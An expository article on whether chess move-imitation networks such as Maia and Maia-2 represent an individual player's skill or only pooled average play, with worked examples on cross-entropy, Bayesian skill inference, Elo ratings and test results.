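# Imitating human players of different skill: do imitators model the player or only average play?

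## Learning to predict the moves of many players

A chess imitator is a program that learns from recorded games to predict a human player's next move. A chess engine, such as Stockfish, instead looks for the move most likely to win. The people whose games the imitator learns from, called its demonstrators, range from beginners who leave their queen where an opponent can take it for free to masters who almost never do. Researchers disagree about whether such a program represents only how people play on average or also how skilled the particular player is. The same question arises for language models, which learn from text by writers of very unequal competence.

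Black's reply to 1.e4, in which White moves the king's pawn two squares, illustrates the difficulty. Chessiverse's *Move Trends by Rating* reports that at a rating of 400, near the bottom of the scale, 62.5% of players answer with the matching pawn move, 1...e5, and only 5.0% with 1...c5, the Sicilian Defence. At 2500, which is master level, 19.4% play 1...e5 and 38.1% play 1...c5. If a network trains on equal numbers of games from each group, about 41% of the replies in its data are 1...e5 and about 22% are 1...c5. The position is the same for both groups, so a network that receives only the board can do no better than predict these averages, which fit neither beginners nor masters.

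### What training rewards

Developers train an imitator by feeding it a position from a recorded game, collecting a probability for each possible next move, and comparing those probabilities with the move the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives its network the arrangement of the pieces and the last six moves by each side. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the written record of the game, a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". Its model is a transformer, the network design behind current language models. It predicts the string one character at a time, so a move's probability comes from the probabilities of the characters that spell it. The model had only the moves and results of about one billion games, without the rules of chess, a view of the board or any player's rating.

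Both teams trained their networks to minimize the cross-entropy loss. For a single position, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's move. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2, and one in a hundred gives about 6.6. Training adjusts the network's weights over many millions of positions to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on whether a move helps to win, so if the human blundered, the network is trained to predict the blunder.

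In an invented example, equal numbers of beginners and masters reached a position with four playable moves and chose as follows.

| Move | Beginners | Masters | Both groups pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A network that sees only the board must produce one list of probabilities for everybody. Write f(m) for the pooled frequency of move m and q(m) for the predicted probability. The average loss is then

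loss = −Σ f(m) × log₂ q(m), summed over the four moves.

Putting 25% on every move gives an average loss of 2 bits. Putting 85% on A and 5% on each of the others gives 2.69 bits, because six players in ten chose something other than A and the loss for each of them is 4.3 bits. Predicting the actual shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives 1.85 bits, the lowest possible average loss.

The reason is that raising a move's predicted probability lowers the loss at a rate proportional to f(m)/q(m), the move's true frequency divided by its current prediction. If all four predictions start at 25%, this ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for D, so moving a little probability from D to A lowers the loss. Such shifts stop helping only when the ratio is the same for all four moves. Since the frequencies and the predictions each add up to 100%, that ratio must be 1, so the predictions equal the frequencies.

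Zhang and colleagues state the general result that, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, predicting the average of the demonstrators' move distributions minimises cross-entropy. This average policy is the frequency of each move in a given position, pooled across all demonstrators.

Real training only approximates this, and the difference matters in chess. Hundreds of billions of positions are possible after four moves by each player, according to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*, and the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. For most positions, then, the network has one human move instead of observed frequencies, and has to estimate from similar positions what a whole population would have played.

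### Whose frequencies the network learns

If the player's rating is added to the input, the network in the four-move case can give beginners one list and masters another. It does best by matching each group's own column. The loss is then 1.69 bits on beginners' moves and 1.36 on masters' moves, an average of 1.52, which is about a third of a bit per move lower than without the rating. The games and the loss function are the same as before.

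What training aims at, in other words, is the move frequencies among the players who share an input. In symbols:

P(move | input) = Σ P(player | input) × P(move | player, input), summed over all the demonstrators.

The first factor is how much weight each demonstrator gets in the average, which depends on what the input reveals. If the input includes a rating, players of a different strength get almost no weight. Other inputs also shift the weights, even the board position alone. After 1.e4 e5, White can play aggressively by bringing the queen out at once with 2.Qh5. According to Chessiverse, this move's share is 10% among beginners and 0% among the strongest players. Training examples from the resulting position therefore come mostly from weak players' games, so the best prediction of Black's reply largely reflects how weak players respond, even when the input includes no rating. A full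 record of the game so far contains more evidence of the players' strength.

The formula describes an ideal learner and does not show how much of this evidence a trained network uses. Zhang and colleagues leave this question out of their theory by assuming that, for any input, every demonstrator is equally likely to have produced the move, which makes all the weights equal. They note that dropping the assumption could change their results.

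The benefit of knowing a player's rating also depends on how the rating groups differ. The Maia models each learn to imitate players in one narrow rating band. Their developers report in the Microsoft Research article that play at a given level has a predictable style of its own, such as an "1100-rated style". They had thought it possible that weak players were just strong players who made random mistakes more often. In that case, a rating would help a network predict how often a player errs, but not which errors to expect.

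### From probabilities to a move

An imitator that has to play a game must turn its probabilities into one move. The direct way is to draw at random, so that a move with a probability of 40% comes up four times in ten. Developers often sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, with a setting called temperature, written τ:

new probability of m = p(m)^(1/τ) / Σ p(n)^(1/τ), where the sum runs over all moves n.

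A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the network learned them. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared and the results are rescaled to total 100%. The pooled 40, 30, 20 and 10% become 53, 30, 13 and 3%. At 0.1 the leading move gets about 95%, and near 0 the imitator plays it almost every time. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At 2, the four moves get 33, 28, 23 and 16%.

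Sampling temperature changes how an imitator plays but not what it has learned, so the same network can play at quite different strengths. At low temperatures, some imitators have outplayed all the players they were trained to imitate. Playing strength is therefore an unreliable guide to whose play an imitator learned.

### Ratings, records and engines

To find out whether an imitator represents skill, researchers need a measure of skill that does not come from the imitator. Chess has had one for decades. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American statistician, devised a system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. If a player leads by d points, the expected score is

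E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player's expected score, E, is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The University at Buffalo's course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) give the example of a player rated 1950 facing one rated 1750. The 200-point lead makes the exponent −0.5, so the stronger player's E is 0.7597, or about 76%. Over a hundred games, that could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and eight losses, or 76 wins and 24 losses. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so someone who keeps scoring above expectation rises until their expected score matches their results.

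The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a 200-point lead gives the same expected score at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The demonstrators' ratings vary widely. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Maia-2* that some players on the site they study are 2,600 points apart. Taken literally, the formula would give the weaker of two such players about one point in three million games.

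Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* checked the simple Elo formula against about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated at least 2000 and found it largely accurate. Its main omission was the advantage of moving first, worth about 35 rating points. Players facing much stronger opponents also did somewhat better than the formula predicts.

Most research on imitators uses games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates players with a later system, Glicko-2. This system adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is and changes a rating more when a run of surprising results suggests that the player's skill has shifted (Glickman, 2000, *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*). New players start at 1500. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, the median is close to that figure, but ratings compare players only within the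 same pool, so a 1500 on Lichess is not equivalent to a 1500 on another site or in a national federation. Even within Lichess, a player has a separate rating for each speed of game.

Few other fields of human decision-making have as much data as chess. By the end of June 2026, Lichess had published 7.95 billion rated games of standard chess and was adding about 85 to 95 million a month. Each record contains every move and both players' ratings. At several dozen moves a game, the records contain hundreds of billions of human decisions, each with an estimate of the player's skill. Researchers can give the rating to the network as an input or use it to sort the games into separate training sets. They can also withhold it during training and use it afterwards to test whether the network has learned to estimate a player's strength.

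A rating is a coarse label because it summarises a player's results over many games, and a player rated 1200 will sometimes find a move that a master would be pleased with. Chess engines can assess single moves. The best engines have ratings above 3600, according to the University at Buffalo notes, while only 13 people have ever reached 2800. An engine scores the position before and after a move, and the drop in the score measures the size of the error. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the results of real games to convert these scores into chances of winning, and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance by at least ten percentage points. About 6% of the games in the Lichess database already include engine evaluations.

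Comparing move frequencies with engine evaluations lets researchers separate how popular a move is from how good it is. Black's reply 2...g6 to the early queen move 2.Qh5 looks natural because it attacks the queen, but it lets the queen take the pawn on e5 with check and then the rook in the corner. According to the Chess.com article *Is Scholars Mate The Best Beginner Opening?*, more than 63 million beginners have fallen for this. In a table of move frequencies for weak players, 2...g6 looks like an ordinary choice, but an engine marks it as a serious mistake whoever plays it.

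Elo ratings are based on game results and engine grades on individual moves, but for groups of players the two agree closely. The University at Buffalo notes plot the average size of players' errors, as graded by an engine, against their Elo ratings in tournament data from 2010 to 2019, and a straight line accounts for almost 99% of the variation. Most text, by contrast, comes without any measure of its author's competence, and no program can grade each sentence as reliably as Stockfish grades a chess move. Zhang and colleagues give much the same reasons for studying chess, which is more constrained than language and has well-tested ways of measuring skill.

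## Average play and a model of the player: what would tell them apart

An imitator can predict a move from the position alone, from the position and the player's rating, or from the position and the moves the player has already made. Write m for the move, s for the position, r for the rating and h for the player's earlier moves. This gives three predictors:

- the average policy, p(m | s)
- the rating-conditioned predictor, p(m | s, r)
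- the history-conditioned predictor, p(m | s, h)

The history-conditioned predictor receives no label, so any adjustment to the player's strength has to come from the moves. Grouping the demonstrators in the earlier formula by their skill, θ, gives its best possible prediction:

p(m | s, h) = Σ P(θ | h) × p(m | s, θ), summed over all skill levels.

The weight P(θ | h) is the posterior probability of skill level θ, meaning its probability given the earlier moves h. It equals the share of players at that level times the probability that such a player would have made each of the moves in h, rescaled so that the weights total 100%.

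This formula assumes that earlier moves matter only for what they reveal about skill. Real players also follow plans they began several moves earlier. Tang and colleagues considered such effects small enough to give Maia-2, their rating-conditioned imitator, only the current position and both players' ratings.

### Two kinds of player

Suppose that half of all players are strong and find the right move 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and find it 50% of the time. Every position is equally hard, and positions carry no information about who is playing. The average policy gives the right move a probability of 0.70 every time. The rating-conditioned predictor gives it 0.90 for a strong player and 0.50 for a weak one. The history-conditioned predictor starts at 0.70 and adjusts after each move. Each right move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each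 error divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1).

| Moves so far | Probability that the player is strong | Predicted probability that the next move is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One right | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| One error | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Five right | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Five right, then one error | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When imitators draw their moves from these probabilities, one that follows the average policy makes ten right moves in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Among the human players the probability is (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2, or 0.175, and nearly all of these runs come from strong players. The history-conditioned imitator matches the human probability because each right move raises the probability that the next is right, and the product over ten moves, 0.70 × 0.757 × 0.806 × …, is 0.175.

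Both imitators nevertheless average seven right moves out of ten. The average policy plays each move correctly with probability 0.7. The history-conditioned imitator plays its second move correctly with probability 0.757 if the first was right and 0.567 if it was wrong, which gives 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.567 = 0.70 overall. The same overall probability holds for every later move, so the mean score cannot distinguish the two imitators. The standard deviation can, since it is 1.4 right moves for the average policy and 2.4 for the history-conditioned imitator, whose runs resemble those of a strong player about half the time and those of a weak player otherwise.

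Move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which an imitator's top prediction is the move the human played, also fails to distinguish the predictors here. If the errors are scattered over several moves, the right move is the most likely choice for both kinds of player, so all three predictors always predict it and match 70% of human moves. Cross-entropy does distinguish them. If we count each move only as right or wrong, the average policy has a loss of 0.88 bits per move and the rating-conditioned predictor has a loss of 0.73. The history-conditioned predictor starts at 0.88 and approaches 0.73 as the game goes on.

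### Why prediction can lead to inference

Training can produce the history-conditioned predictor without anyone programming in Bayes' rule. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider sequences that each come from a hidden source. A network that sees the sequences but not the sources minimizes its expected loss by weighting the possible sources according to the evidence so far. Ortega and colleagues stress that this strategy is adaptive, although its definition as a mixture makes it look like a fixed average.

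Their demonstration uses coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability of heads after t tosses is (number of heads + 1)/(t + 2). They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, on runs of ten tosses. Its memory states formed nearly the same grid as the possible counts of heads and tails, so the network had learned to track the counts used in the formula.

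Training pushes in this direction because using the history lowers the loss. Over a whole game, the history-conditioned predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most −log₂ P(θ), where P(θ) is the source's share at the start. For two equally common kinds of player, that is at most one bit, however long the game lasts. The average policy loses about 0.15 extra bits per move, or about six bits over forty moves.

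The inference works faster when the groups differ more. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, prove a similar result for language models reading prompts. The model identifies the right hidden concept as examples accumulate, if that concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. In the two-type example, each move by a strong player gives about half a bit of evidence, so the odds reach ten to one after about six moves. If the groups instead found the right move 72% and 70% of the time, reaching the same odds would take more than 2,000 moves. An imitator that cannot tell a 1500 player from a 1600 player within one game may therefore still be inferring skill as well as possible.

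These results apply to ideal learners. In experiments on artificial text, Xie and colleagues found that larger networks used examples in the prompt better even when their training loss was the same, so a low loss alone does not show how much a network infers. There is also direct evidence that language models depart from the formula. A Bayesian predictor's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it would reach after the next observation, as with the 0.70 above. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that language models satisfied it over short sequences but drifted from it over longer ones.

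### A rating only selects a smaller crowd

A sceptic can reply that a rating-conditioned predictor still averages over players, only fewer of them. If a rating band contained strong and weak players in equal numbers, the prediction would again be 0.70, even with the rating label. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly describes Maia and Maia-2 as models of populations grouped by skill, not of particular players.

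Finer labels improve predictions. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes an imitator that is also given information about the time on the clock. It predicts human moves 1.34 percentage points more accurately than Maia-3, a recent rating-conditioned imitator, and 4.92 points more accurately when the player is very short of time, though the two systems also differ in their data and training. Other researchers fit a model to one person's games. Even such a model averages over that person's choices, because the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

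Statisticians know this difficulty from medicine and insurance. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of a patient, Alice, whose chance of dying within a year is estimated from the death rate in some group she belongs to. She belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't determine which rate is hers. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) contrasts "groupist" theories, in which probability describes a collection of cases, with "individualist" ones, in which it describes a single case. He quotes Angelina Jolie, who said her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87% but added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid concludes that individual risks make sense only relative to a specified body of information.

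If he is right, the objection also applies to the best possible forecaster of a player's moves and to a coach who has known the player for years, since both would average over whatever they could not observe. So averaging cannot be what disqualifies an imitator from modelling skill. It is more useful to look at how the imitator's averages in different positions relate to one another.

### When averages amount to a model of skill

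A lookup table could record how often players at each rating chose each move in each position. It would predict well wherever it had data. But it would not link play at 1500 to play at 1600 any more closely than to play at any other rating, and it would have no data for a new position.

Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, showed what a more economical description looks like. He was studying intelligence tests and gave each person a single ability, ξ, and each question a single easiness, ε. The probability of a correct answer is then

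p = ξε / (1 + ξε).

Elo's expected score has the same form as Rasch's model, with 10^(rating/400) as the ability and a weaker opponent as an easier question. In the two-type example, strong players have odds of 9 to 1 of finding the right move and weak players have even odds, so their abilities differ by a factor of nine. If weak players find the right move only 20% of the time in a harder position, their odds are 1 to 4, and Rasch's model predicts odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, for strong players. It needs no data on strong players in that position to do this, while the lookup table can't make a prediction without such data.

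The model also accounts for the flawless runs. Rasch assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another, given that person's ability. Across a population, the answers are still correlated, because someone who gets one question right probably has a high ability and will get others right too. To check the model, Rasch proposed dividing people into groups in any way and estimating the relative easiness of two questions in each group. If the model holds, the estimates should differ only by chance.

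Chess skill is unlikely to fit a single number that neatly. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) allows for several skills. It gives each demonstrator a list of aptitudes and each position a list of the aptitudes it requires. Together, these determine the demonstrator's expertise ρ in that position, between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's predicted play is ρ times the best policy plus (1 − ρ) times a uniformly random choice. The method requires a record of who played which game, but not of how good anyone is. It learns expertise and policy together, and it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included chess endgames and robot control.

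Their formula can explain the masters' choices in the invented four-move position from earlier, 70% for A and 10% each for B, C and D, in more than one way. The masters could be playing the best policy with full expertise, or a policy of always choosing A with an expertise of 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/4 is 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and show that comparing related positions can resolve it under certain conditions. A noise level alone also cannot capture characteristic errors like those of the beginners, who chose B half the time and A only 10% of the time, because adding random moves to the masters' policy can never push A below 25%.

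Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Week 8*, describe a chess model that represents the players at each rating with a handful of fitted parameters. They argue that the model's success with so few parameters implies real regularities. Parameter counts can't support the same argument for a neural network, which has millions, so researchers have to look for a compact description of skill inside the network.

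*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the clearest account of what to look for. A language model counts as modelling an author if it infers and represents properties of whoever probably wrote the text, and if those representations cause its continuation to change accordingly. Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some authors believe one set of propositions, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article has one author, whose type is never stated in the text. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions.

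Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author and 33% a B author. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a network that reproduced only the pooled frequencies would write an all-A article about once in a thousand attempts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from those at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A articles, 89% of its output was of type A. The example meets both conditions, but its world has only three types of author, who do not differ in competence. Andreas describes the corresponding evidence from real language models as covering only narrow slices of belief and intention.

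### Six tests and their blind spots

**Prediction by band** compares an imitator's predictions with human moves at each rating. Raw accuracy can mislead because some players are more predictable than others. In the two-type example, the average policy matches 90% of strong players' moves and 50% of weak players' for this reason alone. Researchers can learn more by removing the ratings, or shuffling them among the players, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* applies this check to its clock information, and shuffling it removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points gained in severe time trouble. Most games come from the middle of the skill range, so *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces Maia-3, resamples its training games to represent all levels equally. Even a large gain from the rating doesn't show whether the network has learned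 one scale of skill or a separate set of habits for each band.

Researchers can test **coherence across ratings**, or whether the bands form a scale, by holding the position fixed and changing only the rating. Tang and colleagues call a position monotonic if the predicted probability of the correct move keeps rising with the rating, and transitional if the top prediction changes from an inferior move to the best one and stays there. Maia-2 does much better on the monotonic measure than the original Maia models, which were trained separately. But coherent predictions can still be inaccurate, and people do not improve steadily in every kind of position, so Tang and colleagues encouraged coherence through the network's design instead of imposing it as a rule.

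**Inference without labels** is a test for imitators that never receive a rating. If such an imitator models the player, it should predict better moves after good play and worse moves after bad play, roughly as in the table above. In real games, however, a blunder also changes the position, which may make the next move harder for anyone to find. The position can also reveal the player's skill, as it does after the early queen move 2.Qh5. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes the same effect in text: a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs, without estimating anything about a particular author. A cleaner test compares predictions in two games that reach the same position by different routes, one played well and the other badly. Probes can add evidence that the network's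 activations contain the player's rating, but a probe can succeed on information the network never uses.

**Causal intervention** addresses that weakness by changing the activations and observing the moves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats such changes and ordinary context as two ways to alter a model's weighting of hidden concepts. In the two-type example, an intervention that multiplied the odds of a strong player by 19 would have the same effect as five right moves. Any large enough change to a network will alter its play, so the test needs a control. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, selected positions that Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and solves at high ones. Amplifying internal features related to the relevant chess concepts raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 43%,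 while amplifying random features raised it only to 16%. They also recovered stronger moves by retraining the network's output layer, but caution that this does not show where Maia-2 normally adjusts to a rating.

**Strength in actual play** is the hardest result to interpret, although it is the easiest to understand. At a temperature near 0, the average policy and the history-conditioned imitator in the example both choose the right move every time, so they outscore the strong players, who average nine out of ten. At a temperature of 1, their mean scores are equal, but their game results may still differ. If a single error in ten moves loses the game, the history-conditioned imitator avoids losing about six times as often as the average policy.

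Its play at that temperature depends on a feedback loop, because its own moves become part of the history. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains when this causes trouble. In its example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. An imitator that doesn't know picks a box at random, then treats its choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain of finding the prize. The remedy is for the imitator to stop treating its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. In chess, the board is fully visible and a player's skill doesn't change what a move does to it, so the loop doesn't create this kind of false belief about the position. An early mistake does make further errors more likely, as it would in the record of a weak player. Applying the remedy to the two-type example would keep every prediction at 0.70 and turn the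 imitator back into the average policy.

The remaining test is **transfer beyond the data**, which means trying the imitator on positions unlike those in the training games, pairs of ratings that rarely meet, or a rating above that of any demonstrator. Success would be hard to explain by memorized frequencies. Rasch's model makes this kind of prediction when it gives 69% for a position that no strong player has tried. Failure would be more ambiguous because, as Andreas points out, planning often involves a branching search of unlimited length, which a network with a fixed number of steps cannot in general reproduce. An imitator could therefore correctly represent a player as very strong and still be unable to work out the move that player would find.

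## Giving the imitator the player's rating

The simplest way to make imitators differ in skill is to train each one on different players. In 2020, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues did this with nine networks called Maia. They sorted Lichess games into rating bands 100 points wide, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players were in the same band. Each network trained on 12 million games from one band, and none takes a rating as an input. The lowest, Maia 1100, trained only on games between players rated below 1200.

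Maia's network design comes from AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained through games against itself, and from Leela, AlphaZero's open-source counterpart. Both combine a network that proposes moves with a search through the positions those moves lead to. McIlroy-Young and colleagues kept the network design but dropped the search, so Maia picks its move in a single pass through the network. Search makes engines much stronger, but it made Maia worse at matching human moves. Even ten short explorations per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing the network the last six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points.

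### Nine networks, nine groups of players

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the networks on 10,000 games per rating band from December 2019, a month excluded from the training data. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions for each band. The nine networks would be interchangeable if players of all strengths made much the same moves. Otherwise, each should be most accurate for players rated like those it was trained on, and less accurate for weaker and stronger players.

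The accuracy curves have the second shape. These are the peaks for five of the networks:

| Network | Test band with the highest accuracy | Accuracy there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Most curves peak slightly above the training band, probably because stronger players are more predictable, which raises every model's accuracy at higher ratings. Accuracy was lowest at the largest mismatch, where Maia 1900 matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

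Chess engines behave quite differently on this test. A weakened engine may lose as often as a weak player, but it makes different mistakes. Chess sites usually weaken their computer opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine can look, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried Stockfish at fifteen such limits. It matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that searched deepest were the best predictors even for most weak players. They also tested Leela, whose developers keep copies of the network from every stage of training, so earlier copies can serve as weaker engines. The best copy matched 46% of moves, but none matched one skill level much better than another. One copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

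The Maia networks, however, resemble one another. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, a higher rate of agreement than any Maia had with any version of Stockfish or Leela. So although each network was trained on players from a different rating band, most predictions don't depend on the band.

### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks for the narrower task of predicting whether a player's next move would be a blunder. Half of the test positions came just before a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network given only the board was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time remaining and an engine's evaluation of the position raised accuracy to 71.7%.

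They added all this information at once, so we can't tell how much of the four-point gain came from the ratings. The board alone took the network much further above chance than everything else combined, since some positions are dangerous for nearly everybody.

In another version of the task, the network had to pick out positions in which over 10% of players blundered, from among those that had occurred more than ten times. It was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that grouping the decisions removes some of the noise in individual choices. An average over players is therefore quite informative for predicting errors, and knowing the particular player refines the prediction.

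### One network for every rating

The nine Maia networks were trained separately. Tang and colleagues show why this is a problem with a puzzle in which the player can give checkmate in one move. Maia 1100 finds the mate, but Maia 1700 misses it. Players don't normally forget how to find such mates as they improve, so the discrepancy more likely comes from accidental differences between the networks.

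Maia-2 replaces them with a single network that receives both players' ratings. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million "rapid" games, which on Lichess means roughly 8 to 15 minutes per player. They deliberately included many games between players of unequal strength, which the original Maia had left out.

Maia-2 first converts each player's rating into a list of 128 numbers by looking up the rating's band in a table. Each band has its own list, which is learned in training. Bands are 100 points wide, except that all players up to 1000 share one band and all those above 2000 share another. Tang and colleagues used a table instead of a plain number because they did not expect play to change in proportion to rating. As a result, the input doesn't encode that 1500 lies between 1400 and 1600, and if the network treats the bands as a scale, it has learned to do so from the games.

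A stack of convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring squares, converts the position into eight feature maps, each with one number for every square. These layers don't receive the ratings, so a given position always produces the same eight maps.

An attention block then mixes the maps. For each map, the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The product of map i's query and map j's key determines how much of map j's value goes into the new version of map i. Maia-2 joins the two players' lists end to end, multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector s, and adds s to every query:

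score(i, j) = (qᵢ + s) · kⱼ / √d = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + s · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The first term on the right depends only on the position. The second also depends on the players, and raises or lowers the influence of map j accordingly. The network exponentiates the scores and rescales them to total 100%.

Suppose one map marks pieces the player could capture, another marks threats from the opponent, and their scores for a beginner are 2 and 1. The first map then gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%. If a higher rating adds 1.5 to the second score, the weights become 38% and 62%, so the opponent's threats count for more. The real maps may not correspond to anything a chess player would name. After two of these blocks, the output layers assign a probability to each move.

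Because of this design, Maia-2 uses the same initial description of the board for everyone and then adjusts it to the players. Tang and colleagues examined the adjustment with linear probes on 500,000 positions, changing the rating while keeping the position fixed. After the attention blocks, the probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of a middlegame position more accurately when the rating was higher. The rating did not affect how accurately they recovered simple facts, such as whether the player still had both bishops or could capture the opponent's queen.

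The probes recovered the evaluation less well after the attention blocks than before them, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 computes one assessment of the position and then removes part of it, removing more for weaker players. That would fit Jiao and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that interventions can make Maia-2 play much better moves at low ratings.

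### How much better is the single network?

Tang and colleagues grouped the test players into three rating ranges and averaged the ranges' accuracies with equal weight. They also trained a copy of Maia-2 on only the data available to the original Maia. The figures are percentages of human moves matched.

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2, original Maia's data | Maia-2, all data |
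| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1600 | 51.48 | 50.79 | 48.51 | 51.51 | 51.72 |
| 1600 to 1999 | 49.13 | 52.61 | 52.26 | 53.54 | 54.15 |
| 2000 and above | 45.85 | 50.76 | 53.20 | 53.16 | 53.87 |
| Average | 48.82 | 51.39 | 51.32 | 52.74 | 53.25 |

Maia-2's average of 53.25% is 1.86 points above that of the best single Maia, Maia 1500. But this comparison favors Maia-2, which is given each player's rating, while Maia 1500 predicts the moves of beginners and masters alike. Someone who knew the ratings would use Maia 1100 for the first group, Maia 1500 for the second and Maia 1900 for the third. That combination averages 52.43%, which cuts Maia-2's lead by more than half.

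Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the improvement to Maia-2's design and 27% to its additional data. But the version trained on the original data is only 0.31 points ahead of the combination. The gap is similarly small on a different test set. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines a baseline that always uses the Maia closest to the player's rating. According to *Chessformer*, this baseline matches 51.6% of moves in a large set of blitz games (3 to 8 minutes per player), and Maia-2 matches 52.0%.

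Maia-2's advantage looks larger in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely moves the network is choosing among. Tang and colleagues report 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for Maia 1900, the best of the older networks, a difference of about 0.2 bits per move. It is unclear how much of this comes from modelling skill, because Maia 1900 also has a lower perplexity than Maia 1100 on players below 1600, even though Maia 1100 matches more of those players' moves. Something besides the fit between network and players must be affecting these figures.

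Changing the ratings while keeping the positions fixed shows more directly how Maia-2 uses ratings. Changing the player's own rating altered the top prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. One would expect the opponent's rating to matter less, since a stronger opponent may make a player more careful but does not change which moves are good.

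The 22% for Maia-2 across its whole rating range is about the same as the rate of disagreement between two of the original networks only 200 points apart. Maia 1100 and Maia 1300 predict different moves in 21% of positions, and Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 do so in 35%. The comparison is rough because the test positions differ, but a good part of the disagreement among the separate networks probably comes from training and has little to do with skill.

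### Does better play follow a higher rating?

A model passes the coherence test from the previous section on a given position if its probability for the correct move rises at every step up in rating. Tang and colleagues ran the test on 100,000 positions for which they had engine evaluations, and found that Maia-2 passed in about 27% and the original Maia family in about 1%. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move climbs from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the mate becomes its top prediction at 1500.

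They also counted transitional positions, where the top prediction switches permanently to the best move. The gap is much smaller here, with about 22% of positions being transitional for Maia-2 and 17% for the original networks.

The 27% is far above chance. Nine probabilities can come in 362,880 orders, and only one rises throughout. If the predictions at different ratings were unrelated, about three positions in a million would pass. Even the original Maia's 1% is thousands of times higher. Its networks were trained separately, but they learned from groups of people whose play improves from one band to the next.

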